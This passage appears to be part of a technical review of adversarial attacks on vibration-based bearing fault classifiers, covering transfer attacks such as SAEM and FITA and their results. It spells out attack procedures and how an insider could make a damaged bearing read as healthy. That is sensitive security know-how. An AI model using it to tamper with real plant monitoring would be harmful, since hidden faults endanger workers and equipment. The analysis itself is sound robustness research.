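The network did worse than random guessing (25%) at three of the four speeds. The perturbation budget is less than 1% of the range of the scaled signal, and it is below both values, 0.014 and 0.07, that would fit the energy of Chen and Yan's FGSM perturbations in the earlier example window. If the settings are as listed, a perturbation smaller than Chen and Yan's can remove almost all the accuracy of a network the attacker knows.

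The undefended network is a weak test of the attack, however, because its accuracy beforehand is far below the 99% or more that other researchers get on CWRU. The same architecture reached 99.80% at 1,797 rpm after training that included altered windows, so the undefended network may have been undertrained, and a better version might resist the attack somewhat better. The result at 1,772 rpm is also odd, since accuracy under attack is nearly five times that at any other speed. The load doesn't easily explain this, and the paper's account of the load is unreliable. It describes 1,797 rpm as nearly full load, but Case Western Reserve University lists it as the speed with no load.

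This study and Chen and Yan's use the same test stand, so they provide little evidence about other machines. The closest comparison from another kind of plant is *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2024), which ran six kinds of attack on three networks that diagnose faults in the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical process. One network was fully connected, one recurrent and one convolutional. In the summary by Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues, the recurrent network was the most robust and the fully connected one the most likely to fail. Process data consist of many slow measurements such as temperatures and pressures, so this ranking may not hold for a single fast vibration signal.

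Large pretrained time-series networks are a newer possibility for machine monitoring. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) attacks six of them, including TimesFM and Chronos, on eight datasets, with up to 300 PGD steps of 0.05 each. But it measures errors in forecasts of future values, which can't be converted into success rates for attacks on fault diagnosis. A forecast can get steadily worse as the perturbation grows, whereas a correct diagnosis stays correct until the window crosses a decision boundary.

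## Does an attack carry over to a network the attacker cannot see?

All the attacks described so far, except Habibollahi Najaf Abadi's, need the victim network's weights, but in a plant the network often runs on a guarded server that the attacker cannot reach. The attacker can still train another network for the same task, called the source network, compute the perturbation from its gradient, and feed the altered window to the victim. This is a transfer attack. On bearing recordings, transferred perturbations cause wrong diagnoses, but the damage varies greatly with the choice of source and victim networks.

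### Why a perturbation can work on a second network

A transfer attack, computed on a source network and used on a victim network, works if the loss rises in similar directions for both. *GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on time-series classifiers, states that networks trained for the same task can have similar gradient directions. It advises training the source network on the victim's training data and, ideally, giving it a similar architecture. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues had already found that perturbed time series computed on one architecture also fooled others.

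The linear example from earlier, with 2,048 samples of equal weight and ε = 0.05, shows how much agreement the attacker needs. A perturbation with the right sign at every sample shifts the score by 1.02. If the source network gives the right sign at a fraction p of the samples, the wrong signs cancel part of the effect, and the shift is 1.02 × (2p − 1).

| Share of samples with the right sign | Shift at ε = 0.05 | Compared with the typical shift from random ±ε noise | ε needed to shift the score by 2 |
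|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.02 | 45 times | 0.10 |
| 75% | 0.51 | 23 times | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 9 times | 0.49 |
| 55% | 0.10 | 4.5 times | 0.98 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | no budget is enough |

With 60% agreement, the perturbation still has nine times the effect of random noise, but it needs five times the white-box budget to change the diagnosis. A transferred attack can therefore be much more effective than noise and still fail on most windows.

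The attacker also needs to know how the victim's input is prepared. The source network's windows must match the victim's in length, sampling rate and scaling, or the perturbation won't line up with the victim's input. The attacker needs training data too, and *Robust Adversarial Attacks on Imperfect Deep Neural Networks in Fault Classification* notes that it is difficult to collect enough to build a good substitute for an industrial fault classifier. The bearing experiments below leave out both problems, because the source and victim networks learn from the same recordings, prepared in the same way.

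### Transfer between classifiers of summary statistics

The first transfer attacks on machinery data targeted models that estimate remaining life. In *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)*, Mode and Hoque (2020) attacked two kinds of recurrent network and a convolutional network that predict how long a jet engine will last. They used FGSM and the basic iterative method on NASA's turbofan data, and described the perturbed inputs as highly transferable.

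Habibollahi Najaf Abadi then tested whether attacks transfer between networks on bearing data, using his twelve summary statistics for each 0.1-second stretch of signal. He trained a source network with three hidden layers on 40% of the data, perturbed another 20% with FGSM, and trained the victim networks on the remaining 40%. In this grey-box setting, the attacker has data similar to the victims'.

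He measured the damage with the F1 score, which combines the share of a classifier's fault calls that are correct with the share of faults it finds. A perfect score is 1. The table gives the scores for six of his seven victim models at his largest budget, 0.05. The statistics seem to be standardised, in which case 0.05 is a twentieth of a standard deviation.

| Victim classifier | F1 before the attack | F1 under attack |
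|---|---|---|
| Quadratic discriminant analysis | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Random forest | 1 | 0.83 |
| Decision tree | 1 | 0.91 |
| Small neural network | 1 | 0.95 |
| Support vector machine (non-linear) | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Similarity to the source doesn't reliably predict the damage. The small neural network was the victim most similar to the source, but it lost only 0.05, while the random forest lost 0.17.

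The attack caused false alarms and made the models confuse one fault with another, but it hid almost no faults. At a budget of 0.03, the random forest diagnosed 498 of 658 healthy stretches as ball faults, but it called only 3 of 3,693 faulty stretches healthy. The small neural network called 4 faulty stretches healthy and the decision tree called 1, and both got every healthy stretch right.

The k-nearest-neighbours classifier may have kept its score under attack because the test data overlapped with the training data. It classifies a new point by a vote among the most similar training points. Habibollahi Najaf Abadi had 8,162 stretches of signal from ball faults, which would last over 13 minutes end to end, but the recordings of those faults last about three minutes, so the stretches must overlap heavily. If he split them at random, most test points had near-copies in the training set,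 and a shift of 0.05 would rarely change which points were nearest.

A vibration signal may also be unable to produce the altered statistics. FGSM treats the twelve statistics as independent, but several depend on one another by definition. The crest factor, for example, is the peak divided by the RMS. If a stretch of signal has a peak of 3, an RMS of 1 and a crest factor of 3, lowering all three by 0.03 gives a peak of 2.97 and an RMS of 0.97. Their ratio is 3.06, but the altered crest factor is 2.97, so no signal could have all three values. In the example Habibollahi Najaf Abadi prints, the attack lowered the scaled peak, RMS and crest factor by 0.03 each. An exact check is impossible because the three were scaled separately, but they would be consistent only by coincidence.

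An attacker who can overwrite the statistics inside the monitoring system, as in his scenario, can still inject such values, but one who alters the vibration can't. The impossible combinations might also explain why quadratic discriminant analysis did so badly. It models how the statistics vary together within each class, so a point that breaks their usual relationships lies far from every class and is classified almost arbitrarily.

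### Adding the spectrogram to the attack

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran the fullest transfer experiment on raw vibration, in *Evaluating practical adversarial robustness of fault diagnosis systems via spectrogram-aware ensemble method*. They assume a sensor sends its signal through an embedded device to a server that runs the diagnosis network. The server is well protected, so the attacker tampers with the signal on the device.

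The study used the four-class version of the CWRU task, with drive-end recordings at 48 kHz and all loads and pit sizes pooled, which gave 8,168 windows. Each window had 2,048 samples, scaled to the range −1 to 1, and ε was 0.1. The researchers trained five networks: WDCNN, a fully connected network (MLP), a one-dimensional convolutional network (CNN), a recurrent network (LSTM), and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), whose filters skip samples to cover longer stretches. They used each network as the source for attacks on the other four, which gave 20 pairs.

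Kim and colleagues noticed that PGD raised the source network's loss quickly but hardly changed the window's spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency is at each moment. Healthy and faulty bearings have clearly different spectrograms, and this difference does not depend on the network. So they added the spectrogram to the attack, hoping the result would depend less on the source network, and called this the spectrogram-aware ensemble method (SAEM).

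To make a spectrogram, a computer cuts the window into short overlapping segments and calculates the strength of each frequency within each one. SAEM compares two spectrograms by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they have the same pattern and 0 if they have no frequencies in common at any moment. With S for the spectrogram, x for the original window, δ for the perturbation and x* for a window from another class, the added loss is:

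1 − cos(S(x + δ), S(x)) + max(0, cos(S(x + δ), S(x*)) − γ)

The first part grows as the altered window's spectrogram moves away from the original's, and the second grows as it approaches the spectrogram of x*. The margin γ is 0 in their experiments. For example, if the original and x* have a similarity of 0.5, the loss starts at 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. If the attack lowers the altered window's similarity to the original to 0.7 and raises its similarity to x* to 0.8, the loss rises to 1 − 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.1.

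The whole attack then works like this:

1. Pick a random training window x* with a different label from x, and start with a perturbation of zero.
2. Compute the source network's cross-entropy loss on the altered window.
3. Compute the spectrogram loss twice, once with segments of 128 samples and once with segments of 1,024.
4. Multiply the two spectrogram losses by 100 and add them to the cross-entropy.
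5. Move the perturbation a small step in the direction that raises the total, and project it back so that no sample has changed by more than 0.1.
6. Stop if the source network gives the altered window the label of x*. Otherwise repeat from step 2, up to ten steps in all.
7. Give the altered window to the victim.

At step 5, the paper's equation uses the sign of the gradient, as PGD does, but its algorithm listing uses the gradient itself.

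Shorter segments show more detail in time but less in frequency. At 48 kHz, a 128-sample segment lasts 2.7 milliseconds. Outer-race impacts at 1,750 rpm are about 9.6 milliseconds apart, so the spectrogram can show the bursts separately, but it can only distinguish frequencies at least about 375 Hz apart. A 1,024-sample segment can distinguish frequencies 47 Hz apart but covers two impacts at once.

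This attack is untargeted despite x*, since Kim and colleagues count any wrong diagnosis as a success. Lee and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, later changed the frequency content in a different way and tested the new method on attacks that force a "healthy" diagnosis.

### What happened to the victim networks

Kim and colleagues compared SAEM with other attacks at the same budget and with ten steps for the iterative ones. Averaged over the 20 pairs, accuracy on CWRU fell by 24 percentage points under FGSM, 22 under PGD and 41 under SAEM. It fell by 29 points under NIA, an attack from speech recognition that adds noise during the search.

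They repeated the test on their own rig, a shaft with three bearings, turning at 900 rpm under a load of 200 kilograms-force. They used the signal from the bearing nearest the motor, which also picked up vibration from the other two. On this rig the falls were 28 points for FGSM, 32 for PGD, 33 for NIA and 38 for SAEM, so SAEM's lead over PGD shrank from 19 points to 6.

The next table gives the fall for each victim, averaged over its four source networks.

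| Victim network | CWRU: FGSM | CWRU: PGD | CWRU: SAEM | Own rig: FGSM | Own rig: PGD | Own rig: SAEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WDCNN | 10 | 9 | 28 | 9 | 4 | 15 |
| MLP | 21 | 20 | 47 | 24 | 23 | 26 |
| CNN | 22 | 20 | 43 | 37 | 50 | 57 |
| TCN | 30 | 20 | 38 | 32 | 38 | 47 |
| LSTM | 40 | 40 | 48 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Mean | 24 | 22 | 41 | 28 | 32 | 38 |

The results tables give the drop in accuracy but not the accuracy before the attack. If that was close to 100%, the networks still classified about six windows in ten correctly under SAEM, well above the 25% expected from guessing. With full access, Chen and Yan's untargeted PGD caused errors on more than nine windows in ten for every network. The two studies differ in budget, number of classes and sampling rate, so the gap only roughly indicates how much less effective an attack is without the weights.

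On the rig, PGD cut accuracy by an average of 73 points when the source and victim were both among the CNN, TCN and LSTM, and by 15 points across the other 14 pairs. All three networks, including the LSTM, use convolutional layers, which fits the advice of Baronov and colleagues to choose a similar architecture. With the MLP as the source, PGD cut accuracy by only 0 to 3 points. Similarity mattered much less on CWRU, where the average fall was 27 points among the same three networks and 20 points across the other pairs.

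The MLP's accuracy as a victim on the rig may have fallen because of the strength of the perturbation, whatever its direction, rather than because the attacks transferred. It fell by 22 to 28 points for every source network and all five attacks, including TIFGSM, an image attack that smooths the gradient and did almost nothing to most of the other victims on the rig. If the classes were of similar size, a network that misclassified one of the four whenever a window was disturbed would show this pattern. As calculated earlier, a budget of 0.1 on this scale can leave a spiky window with a signal-to-noise ratio of only 2 dB. The paper gives no result for random noise of the same energy, which would separate the effect of strength from that of transfer.

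The TIFGSM figures for CWRU match PGD's to two decimal places for all 20 pairs, but on the rig the average fall is 8 points with TIFGSM and 32 with PGD. Either the smoothing had no effect on CWRU or the table contains an error, so I wouldn't draw any conclusion from the TIFGSM column.

### Why more steps can weaken the attack

More steps almost always help an attacker who has the network's weights, but Kim and colleagues found that adding steps sometimes made PGD less effective against an unseen network. They call this overfitting to the source network, by analogy with a network that memorises its training data.

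PGD's first step uses the gradient at the original window, where two networks trained on the same recordings probably depend on many of the same features. Later steps use the gradient at windows the attack has already altered to raise the source's loss. They keep raising that loss, but increasingly by exploiting details of the source's weights that the victim doesn't share. In the linear example, the fraction of samples with the right sign for the victim would fall with each step.

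Image researchers know this problem well. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via High-Frequency Augmentation and Hierarchical-Gradient Fusion* (2025) tries to reduce it by amplifying selected frequencies of the image during the attack and combining gradients at several scales. But more steps don't always make an attack transfer worse. In *Enhancing robustness of data-driven SHM models*, which tested attacks on classifiers of sensor data from structures, the many-step attack was expected to transfer worse but transferred better. On Kim and colleagues' own rig, PGD transferred better than FGSM in 10 of the 20 pairs, worse in 8 and equally well in 2.

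FGSM's small lead on CWRU could come partly from its perturbations having more energy, since PGD can leave some samples short of the full budget. The extra energy helps little against the source network, where direction matters most, but it could help against a victim network whose gradient the attacker can only guess.

SAEM kept improving as Kim and colleagues added steps. This makes sense if the spectrogram loss mostly determines the perturbation, because that loss doesn't involve the source network. It would also explain why the choice of source made hardly any difference on CWRU, where SAEM cut WDCNN's accuracy by 28 or 29 points and the MLP's by 46 or 47 from all four sources. The spectrogram loss is multiplied by 100, so it probably far outweighs the cross-entropy. Kim and colleagues compared this weight with zero, which is ordinary PGD, but they didn't try the spectrogram loss alone.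 An attacker might not need a source network for this method, only some recordings of the other class.

In one example, a healthy window altered by PGD still had the spectrogram of a healthy bearing, but the version altered by SAEM looked more like an inner-race fault. If the perturbation adds the actual frequency pattern of a fault, an engineer reading the spectrogram might make the same mistake as the network. SAEM's 41 points would then include some errors that a budget of 0.1 would cause in any sensible method of diagnosis. I think this makes SAEM a better measure of the danger from tampering than of any flaw specific to neural networks.

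### WDCNN as victim and as source

WDCNN was the hardest network to fool on both datasets. FGSM and PGD lowered its accuracy by 9 or 10 points on CWRU, about half the drop for the next most resistant network. Its wide first-layer filters, designed to cope with noise, probably help. If a perturbation from a network with narrow filters changes sign every few samples, much of it cancels within a 64-sample filter whose weights vary slowly. Chen and Yan's untargeted attacks, computed on WDCNN itself, fooled it on nearly every window, so its resistance depends on the attacker not having its weights.

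Transfer isn't symmetric either. On CWRU, PGD attacks transferred best from WDCNN, with an average fall of 28 points in the other four networks, but PGD attacks from those four hardly affected WDCNN.

The "ensemble" in SAEM's name added very little. Kim and colleagues tested 15 combinations of segment lengths with WDCNN as the source.

| Segment lengths, in samples | Average fall in accuracy, in percentage points |
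|---|---|
| 4 | 23.60 |
| 128 | 41.03 |
| 512 | 41.81 |
| 1,024 | 41.37 |
| 128 and 1,024 | 42.73 |
| 128, 512 and 1,024 | 41.32 |
| 4, 128, 512 and 1,024 | 41.39 |

The best pair of segment lengths beat the best single length by 0.92 points, and adding a third length removed this gain. The pair was chosen because it had the highest score of the 15 pairs, so part of its small lead may be luck. Only the 4-sample length made a clear difference. It is too short to separate frequencies less than 12 kHz apart, and it did worse than PGD. Nearly all of SAEM's advantage over PGD therefore comes from using a spectrogram loss with segments of reasonable length.

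### Querying the victim network

An attacker who can send signals to the victim and read its answers doesn't need a source network. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), which tests classifiers used in cybersecurity, describes three such methods. ZOO estimates the gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the output changes. Square Attack tries random changes within the budget and keeps those that help the attack. Both normally use the network's scores, while HopSkipJump needs only the final diagnosis.

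These methods would be slow on a vibration window. Estimating one full gradient for 2,048 samples by raising and lowering each in turn takes 4,096 queries, so ten PGD steps take about 41,000. WDCNN could process them in about half a minute, at 0.7 milliseconds each, but a monitoring system that gives one diagnosis per 0.17-second window would take about two hours. The attacker would also have to replay the same recorded window throughout, with tiny changes, because the live signal never repeats exactly. Practical versions use fewer queries by estimating only part of the gradient at a time.

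The closest industrial test of a black-box attack used data from a chemical process and steel plates rather than vibration. *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense* (Zhuo, Shardt and Ge, 2022) tested an attacker who can change only one variable. On the simulated Tennessee Eastman chemical process, the attack succeeded almost as often as the strongest gradient-based white-box attack, which changes every variable. On a dataset of steel plate faults, it succeeded more often. In a chemical plant, one variable can be the reading of a temperature sensor, so the attack corresponds to controlling a single instrument. In a vibration window, the equivalent is changing one of 2,048 samples. This is a much tighter limit, because an attacker who controls the single accelerometer can change every sample.

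Some papers use "black-box" for attacks that need the victim network's gradient. *SCS-JPGD* says its attack misleads black-box models, but the attack uses the victim's gradient, and the paper includes no transfer test. Baronov and colleagues train a second network to output the perturbation directly, so the attacker needs no gradient during the attack. But training that network requires the victim's gradient, or perturbations already computed from it.

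### One perturbation for every window

An attacker could use a universal perturbation, a single fixed pattern that causes errors on most inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found such patterns for image classifiers and showed that they also worked well on networks other than the one used to compute them. The attacker would need the source network only once, to compute the pattern, and wouldn't have to compute anything while the machine is running.

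There appears to be no published test of whether attacks transfer between networks on a vibration fault classifier. The closest result for machinery again concerns the remaining life of jet engines. *ConfGuard* (2026), a study of maintenance systems built around language models, uses universal perturbations that Basak and colleagues computed for NASA's turbofan data. It reports that these perturbations transferred across networks.

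Vibration would add a difficulty that photographs don't have, because a window can start at any point in the shaft's turn and a fixed pattern would have to work wherever the bursts fall. An attacker who adds the pattern to the continuous signal, rather than to the finished windows, also wouldn't know where each window begins. The pattern would have to work at every offset, up to 2,048 of them if it repeats once per window.

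## Can a chosen misdiagnosis carry over to an unseen network?

The transfer attacks in the previous section only had to cause some error. Making an unseen network output "healthy" for a damaged bearing is harder, and ordinary gradient attacks rarely succeed. Lee and colleagues tested both goals on the same networks. Their PGD attack had little effect on most victim networks when it aimed for one chosen diagnosis. An attack that also imitated the frequency content of the chosen class was considerably more effective.

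### Six networks and two goals

Lee and colleagues used the same version of the CWRU task as Kim and colleagues. They also used a test rig at Dongguk University in Seoul, with the same speed, load and number of bearings as Kim and colleagues' own rig. They sampled its vibration at 10 kHz, so a 2,048-sample window covers about three shaft turns, compared with just over one on CWRU.

The experiments used six trained networks: an MLP, a TCN, WDCNN, CNN1D (a convolutional network with residual connections), LSTM-FCN and GRU-FCN. The last two each combine a convolutional branch with a recurrent one and differ in the type of recurrent cell. Each network served as the source for attacks on the other five, giving 30 source-target pairs per dataset. The perturbation budget was 0.1 on windows scaled from −1 to 1, and the iterative attacks took ten steps.

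Lee and colleagues used the macro-averaged F1 score for both their random scenario, where the attack aims for any error, and their targeted scenario, where it aims for a chosen diagnosis. This score is the mean of the F1 scores for each class, so a small class counts as much as a large one.

The macro-averaged F1 score measures errors of every kind, even in the targeted scenario. Suppose each of the four classes has 100 windows, and an attack makes the network diagnose all the inner-race windows as healthy. The score falls from 1 to 0.67. It falls to the same value if the attack makes the network diagnose them as ball faults instead, although only the first attack hides the damage. If an attack made the network call every window healthy, the score would be 0.10. A score of 0 means that the network got no window right.

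### Imitating the spectrum of another class

In the CWRU data, the average spectrum of a healthy bearing has peaks near 4.2 and 8.4 kHz. These peaks were missing when PGD and FGSM made a network diagnose an inner-race fault as healthy. Like Kim and colleagues, Lee and colleagues wanted an attack based on frequency patterns that don't depend on the network.

Their method, the frequency information-based transfer attack (FITA), therefore changes the spectrum deliberately:

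1. Compute the spectrum of every available window and average the magnitudes within each class. This gives one reference spectrum per class.
2. Choose a class other than the true one, either at random or because the attacker wants that diagnosis.
3. Run the same kind of ten-step search as SAEM, but replace its spectrogram loss with a triplet loss, which compares the window's spectrum with the two reference spectra. The weight on this loss is again 100.

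With F for the altered window's spectrum, φ_y for the reference spectrum of its true class and φ_c for that of the chosen class, the triplet loss is:

max(‖F − φ_y‖² − ‖F − φ_c‖² + ξ, 0)

Each ‖·‖² is a sum of squared differences over all frequencies, and ξ is a constant, set to 1. If the squared distances are 50 to the true class and 40 to the chosen class, the loss is 50 − 40 + 1 = 11. If the attack changes them to 70 and 20, the loss rises to 51. Lee and colleagues include the distance to the chosen class because only pushing the spectrum away from its true class could produce a spectrum that matches no machine state.

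The formula has a problem as printed. Training normally minimises a triplet loss, and the floor at zero means an example no longer affects training once it is clearly closer to its own class. FITA maximises the loss instead, and an ordinary window starts closer to its own class. If its squared distances are 10 to its own class and 60 to the other, for example, the formula gives −49, which the floor raises to 0. A small change to the window leaves the loss at 0, so the gradient is zero and the frequency term has no effect. The altered signals did show higher peaks at 4.2 and 8.4 kHz, so the code that produced them probably has no floor.

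FITA also compares the window with a class average, whereas SAEM uses a single window from another class. FITA computes one spectrum for the whole window, which does not directly show when the bursts occur.

### What happened to the victim networks

The table gives the macro-averaged F1 of the five victims on CWRU with WDCNN as the source.

| Victim network | PGD, any error | PGD, chosen diagnosis | FITA, any error | FITA, chosen diagnosis |
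|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.81 | 0.997 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| TCN | 0.78 | 0.998 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| LSTM-FCN | 0.58 | 1.000 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| GRU-FCN | 0.51 | 0.997 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| CNN1D | 0.69 | 0.999 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Mean | 0.68 | 0.998 | 0.57 | 0.80 |

Untargeted PGD caused many errors, but PGD targeted at a chosen diagnosis caused almost none, even counting misdiagnoses other than the chosen one.

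Kim and colleagues left open whether transferred perturbations do damage through their direction or only through their strength, and the FGSM results help to answer this. FGSM moves practically every sample by the full budget, whether or not the attack is targeted. With WDCNN as the source, the mean F1 was 0.67 after untargeted FGSM and 0.996 after FGSM aimed at a chosen misdiagnosis. The two kinds of perturbation had nearly equal energy, so direction must account for most of the errors on CWRU.

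The MLP on the Dongguk rig is again an exception. Under the four standard attacks in the targeted scenario, its F1 was between 0.87 and 0.90 for every source network, so attack strength alone probably explains its errors.

Averaging over all 30 pairs gives a less flattering picture of FITA than the WDCNN rows do.

| Data and goal | PGD, 30 pairs | FITA, 30 pairs | PGD, WDCNN as source | FITA, WDCNN as source |
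|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWRU, any error | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| CWRU, chosen diagnosis | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.998 | 0.80 |
| Dongguk rig, any error | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Dongguk rig, chosen diagnosis | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.64 |

FITA's advantage over PGD is mainly in forcing a chosen diagnosis, where it lowered F1 by 13 points more on CWRU and 17 points more on the rig. The two methods tied at causing any error on the rig, although PGD was clearly better when the source network was LSTM-FCN or GRU-FCN, and FITA was better when it was the MLP or WDCNN.

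The two recurrent networks, LSTM-FCN and GRU-FCN, are also the main exception to the finding that chosen diagnoses don't transfer. On CWRU, targeted PGD computed on LSTM-FCN left GRU-FCN with an F1 of 0.33, and targeted PGD computed on GRU-FCN left LSTM-FCN with 0.10. On the rig, untargeted PGD computed on either network reduced the other's F1 to 0. The TCN belongs to the same group on the rig, where targeted PGD left an average F1 of 0.31 over the six ordered pairs of these three networks.

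LSTM-FCN and GRU-FCN are nearly the same design, which probably explains most of this. Similarly, *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* found that untargeted attacks on image classifiers transferred almost perfectly between versions of one architecture with different depths, but often much less well to other architectures. An attacker who correctly guesses the victim network's design may therefore not need FITA.

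WDCNN was the most resistant network on CWRU. Under targeted FITA, it scored 0.97 to 0.98 there across all five sources, and 0.69 to 0.81 on the rig. As with SAEM, the CWRU scores hardly depend on the source.

F1 doesn't measure how many faults the networks reported as healthy, so Lee and colleagues also measured success rates for pairs of true and chosen states. They used WDCNN as the source and averaged the results over the five victims. FITA had the highest success rates, and its lead was largest when it made the networks diagnose the three fault states as healthy. This is the study's most direct evidence that an attacker without the victim's weights could cause missed alarms.

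### Why a chosen diagnosis transfers less well

According to *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021), whether an adversarial example transfers depends only on where the decision boundaries of the source and victim networks lie around it. To cause any error, the altered vibration window must leave the region where the victim gives the true diagnosis. To force a chosen diagnosis, it must land in the victim's region for that diagnosis, although the attacker aimed using the source's boundaries.

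In the earlier linear examples, the window from a bearing with an inner-race fault needed a budget of 0.05 to be misread as a ball fault and at least 0.15 to be misread as healthy. If the source network gives the right sign for only 75% of the samples, the perturbation has half its effect and both budgets double, to 0.10 and 0.30. An attacker with a budget of 0.15 and the victim's weights could just reach either diagnosis. Without the weights, the same attacker could still make the network report a ball fault, but not a healthy bearing.

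*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reported the same pattern in images. The network used to compute the altered images gave them the chosen label, but other networks rarely did.

Accelerometer data from wearable devices are closer to vibration data. Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020), in *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, trained a small neural network and five other classifiers to recognise activities such as walking from 45 summary statistics. They computed perturbations on the neural network using the basic iterative method, with a large perturbation budget of 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. On one dataset, the other classifiers gave a wrong answer for 84% to 90% of the windows, but gave the chosen answer, "sitting", for only 25% to 42%. The first range overstates the attack's effect because those classifiers already misclassified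 15% to 27% of test windows.

Targeted attacks transfer poorly partly because they are stopped too early. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) found that untargeted attacks on image classifiers reach their best transfer within a few steps, while targeted ones need far more. They computed targeted perturbations on one network, ResNet-50, and tested them on another, DenseNet-121. With cross-entropy loss, the success rate rose from 26.9% after 20 steps to 42.6% after 300. With a loss that raises the chosen class's logit, it rose from 29.3% to 72.5% over the same steps. Their perturbation budget was about 6% of the input range, close to the 5% that Lee and colleagues allowed.

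Current practice in image research follows this finding. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), runs untargeted attacks for 10 steps and targeted ones for 300. Lee and colleagues used ten PGD steps for both goals. They found that FITA's results stayed stable beyond about ten steps, but they report no such test for PGD. Some of the gap between 0.68 and 0.998 may therefore come from stopping PGD too early.

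More steps are unlikely to close the gap completely. When Zhao and colleagues used VGG16 as the source, targeted success with cross-entropy stayed below 1% on all three victim networks even after 300 steps. In the benchmark, one targeted method succeeded on every image against its source network but on only 1% to 14% of images against seven other undefended networks. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the source.

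The remaining explanation is that different networks learn some of the same features. When Zhao and colleagues removed the limit on the perturbation, the altered images began to show recognisable features of the chosen class. They concluded that targeted attacks transfer by using shared features that people can also recognise, while untargeted attacks can exploit patterns that are meaningless to people. This explanation fits FITA well, since any competent fault classifier could learn the healthy spectrum.

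In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) attacked speech recognition networks pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled speech, using perturbations 30 dB below the speech. On six unseen networks pretrained on the same kind of recordings, the attack reproduced 50% to 81% of the chosen text. On four networks without this pretraining, it reproduced only 6% to 8%, though it still made them get most words wrong. Olivier and colleagues argue that the pretraining makes different networks learn overlapping features. If plants begin to build fault classifiers on shared pretrained networks, forced misdiagnoses may transfer better than they did between the six networks of Lee and colleagues, which did not share pretraining.

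### What the attacker has to know

In the setting Lee and colleagues call black-box, the source and victim networks learned from the same dataset with the same four labels. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, measured how much such overlap helps an untargeted attack on image classifiers. Using three source networks that shared the victims' training data and classes, they lowered the victims' accuracy by 58 percentage points. When they trained the same three architectures on images they had collected separately, accuracy fell by 34 to 54 points, with larger falls when the source networks distinguished more classes. With four source networks, accuracy fell by 72 points with shared data and 58 to 61 points without.

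FITA probably depends more on shared data than PGD does, because it needs labelled recordings of the state it imitates. The peaks at 4.2 and 8.4 kHz probably come from the motor, the housing or another part of the Case Western stand, since a healthy bearing has no pit to produce impacts at a regular rate. An attacker who averaged healthy spectra from another machine might therefore add peaks that the victim network has not learned to associate with health. Lee and colleagues always took the reference spectra from the dataset under attack, so their results don't cover this case.

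An insider at the plant, or anyone else who can record the sensor's output while the machine is healthy, could collect the data needed to make a fault look like normal operation. Recordings of a particular fault are harder to get, so a missed alarm is easier to prepare than a convincing false report of, say, an outer-race fault.

### Who would be misled by the imitated spectrum?

Lee and colleagues describe FITA's signals as imperceptible in both the waveform and the spectrum, but in different senses. The altered waveform looks like the original, while the spectrum changes notably and looks more like that of a healthy bearing.

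Such a spectrum could mislead an engineer or software that has only a reference picture of a healthy bearing and checks whether the main peaks are present. An engineer who has last week's spectrum from the same machine would see new peaks, which are a reason to investigate.

The fault's own pattern also largely survives. The tallest sample in a scaled window is at 1 or −1, and a perturbation budget of 0.1 can't bring it closer to zero than 0.9. If the window contains sharp bursts from a pit, the tallest keep at least nine tenths of their height. Engineers often look for such damage with envelope analysis, which extracts the outline of the bursts and measures how often they repeat. Adding a steady tone at 4.2 kHz doesn't remove that repetition. The perturbation is more likely to hide a weak fault, such as a pit on a ball, whose bursts may be little taller than 0.1 on the scaled signal.

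Lee and colleagues support their claim only with plots of example signals, not with tests on analysts, RMS or kurtosis alarms, or automatic detectors. They could test it with their existing data by showing vibration analysts a mix of original and altered recordings, including the envelope spectra, and asking which bearings are damaged. A detector like the one Sokerin and colleagues trained for other time series could be used to test whether software can distinguish the original recordings from the altered ones.

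## Could such a perturbation arise on a working machine?

In the experiments described so far, researchers cut and scaled a recording and then added the perturbation on a computer. An attacker at a plant would have less control. They could change either the numbers a sensor has already produced or the vibration it measures. The published attacks change the numbers, and there appears to be no published attempt to introduce a gradient-computed perturbation into the vibration itself.

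### Altered numbers and altered vibration

Kim and colleagues describe an attacker who changes the sensor's readings on the device between the sensor and the protected server. In the similar system that Lee and colleagues describe, this device also processes the readings before forwarding them. If that processing includes cutting the signal into windows and scaling them, an attacker there can alter the network's input directly, as the experiments assume. If the server does that work, the attacker has to alter the raw signal without knowing where each window will start or what scale the server will use.

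Timing also makes it harder to alter the vibration itself than to alter stored data. The gradient for the first sample in a window depends on all the others, so an attacker cannot compute it until the window is complete. Stored windows are already complete. But a 2,048-sample window at 12 kHz takes 0.17 seconds to record, and by then its first vibrations have already reached the sensor. An attacker who alters the vibration therefore has to prepare the perturbation from earlier recordings and rely on the machine's vibration repeating.

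The table lists what a computed perturbation takes for granted.

| Assumption | What happens on a machine | Closest test with vibration data |
|---|---|---|
| The perturbation lines up with the window's start | The monitoring system decides where windows start | No published test |
| The attacker knows the scaling | Each new window may have a different peak, and so a different scale | No published test on unscaled signals |
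| Speed and load stay constant | Both vary with the work the machine does | *SCS-JPGD* covers four motor speeds, but computes a new perturbation for each window |
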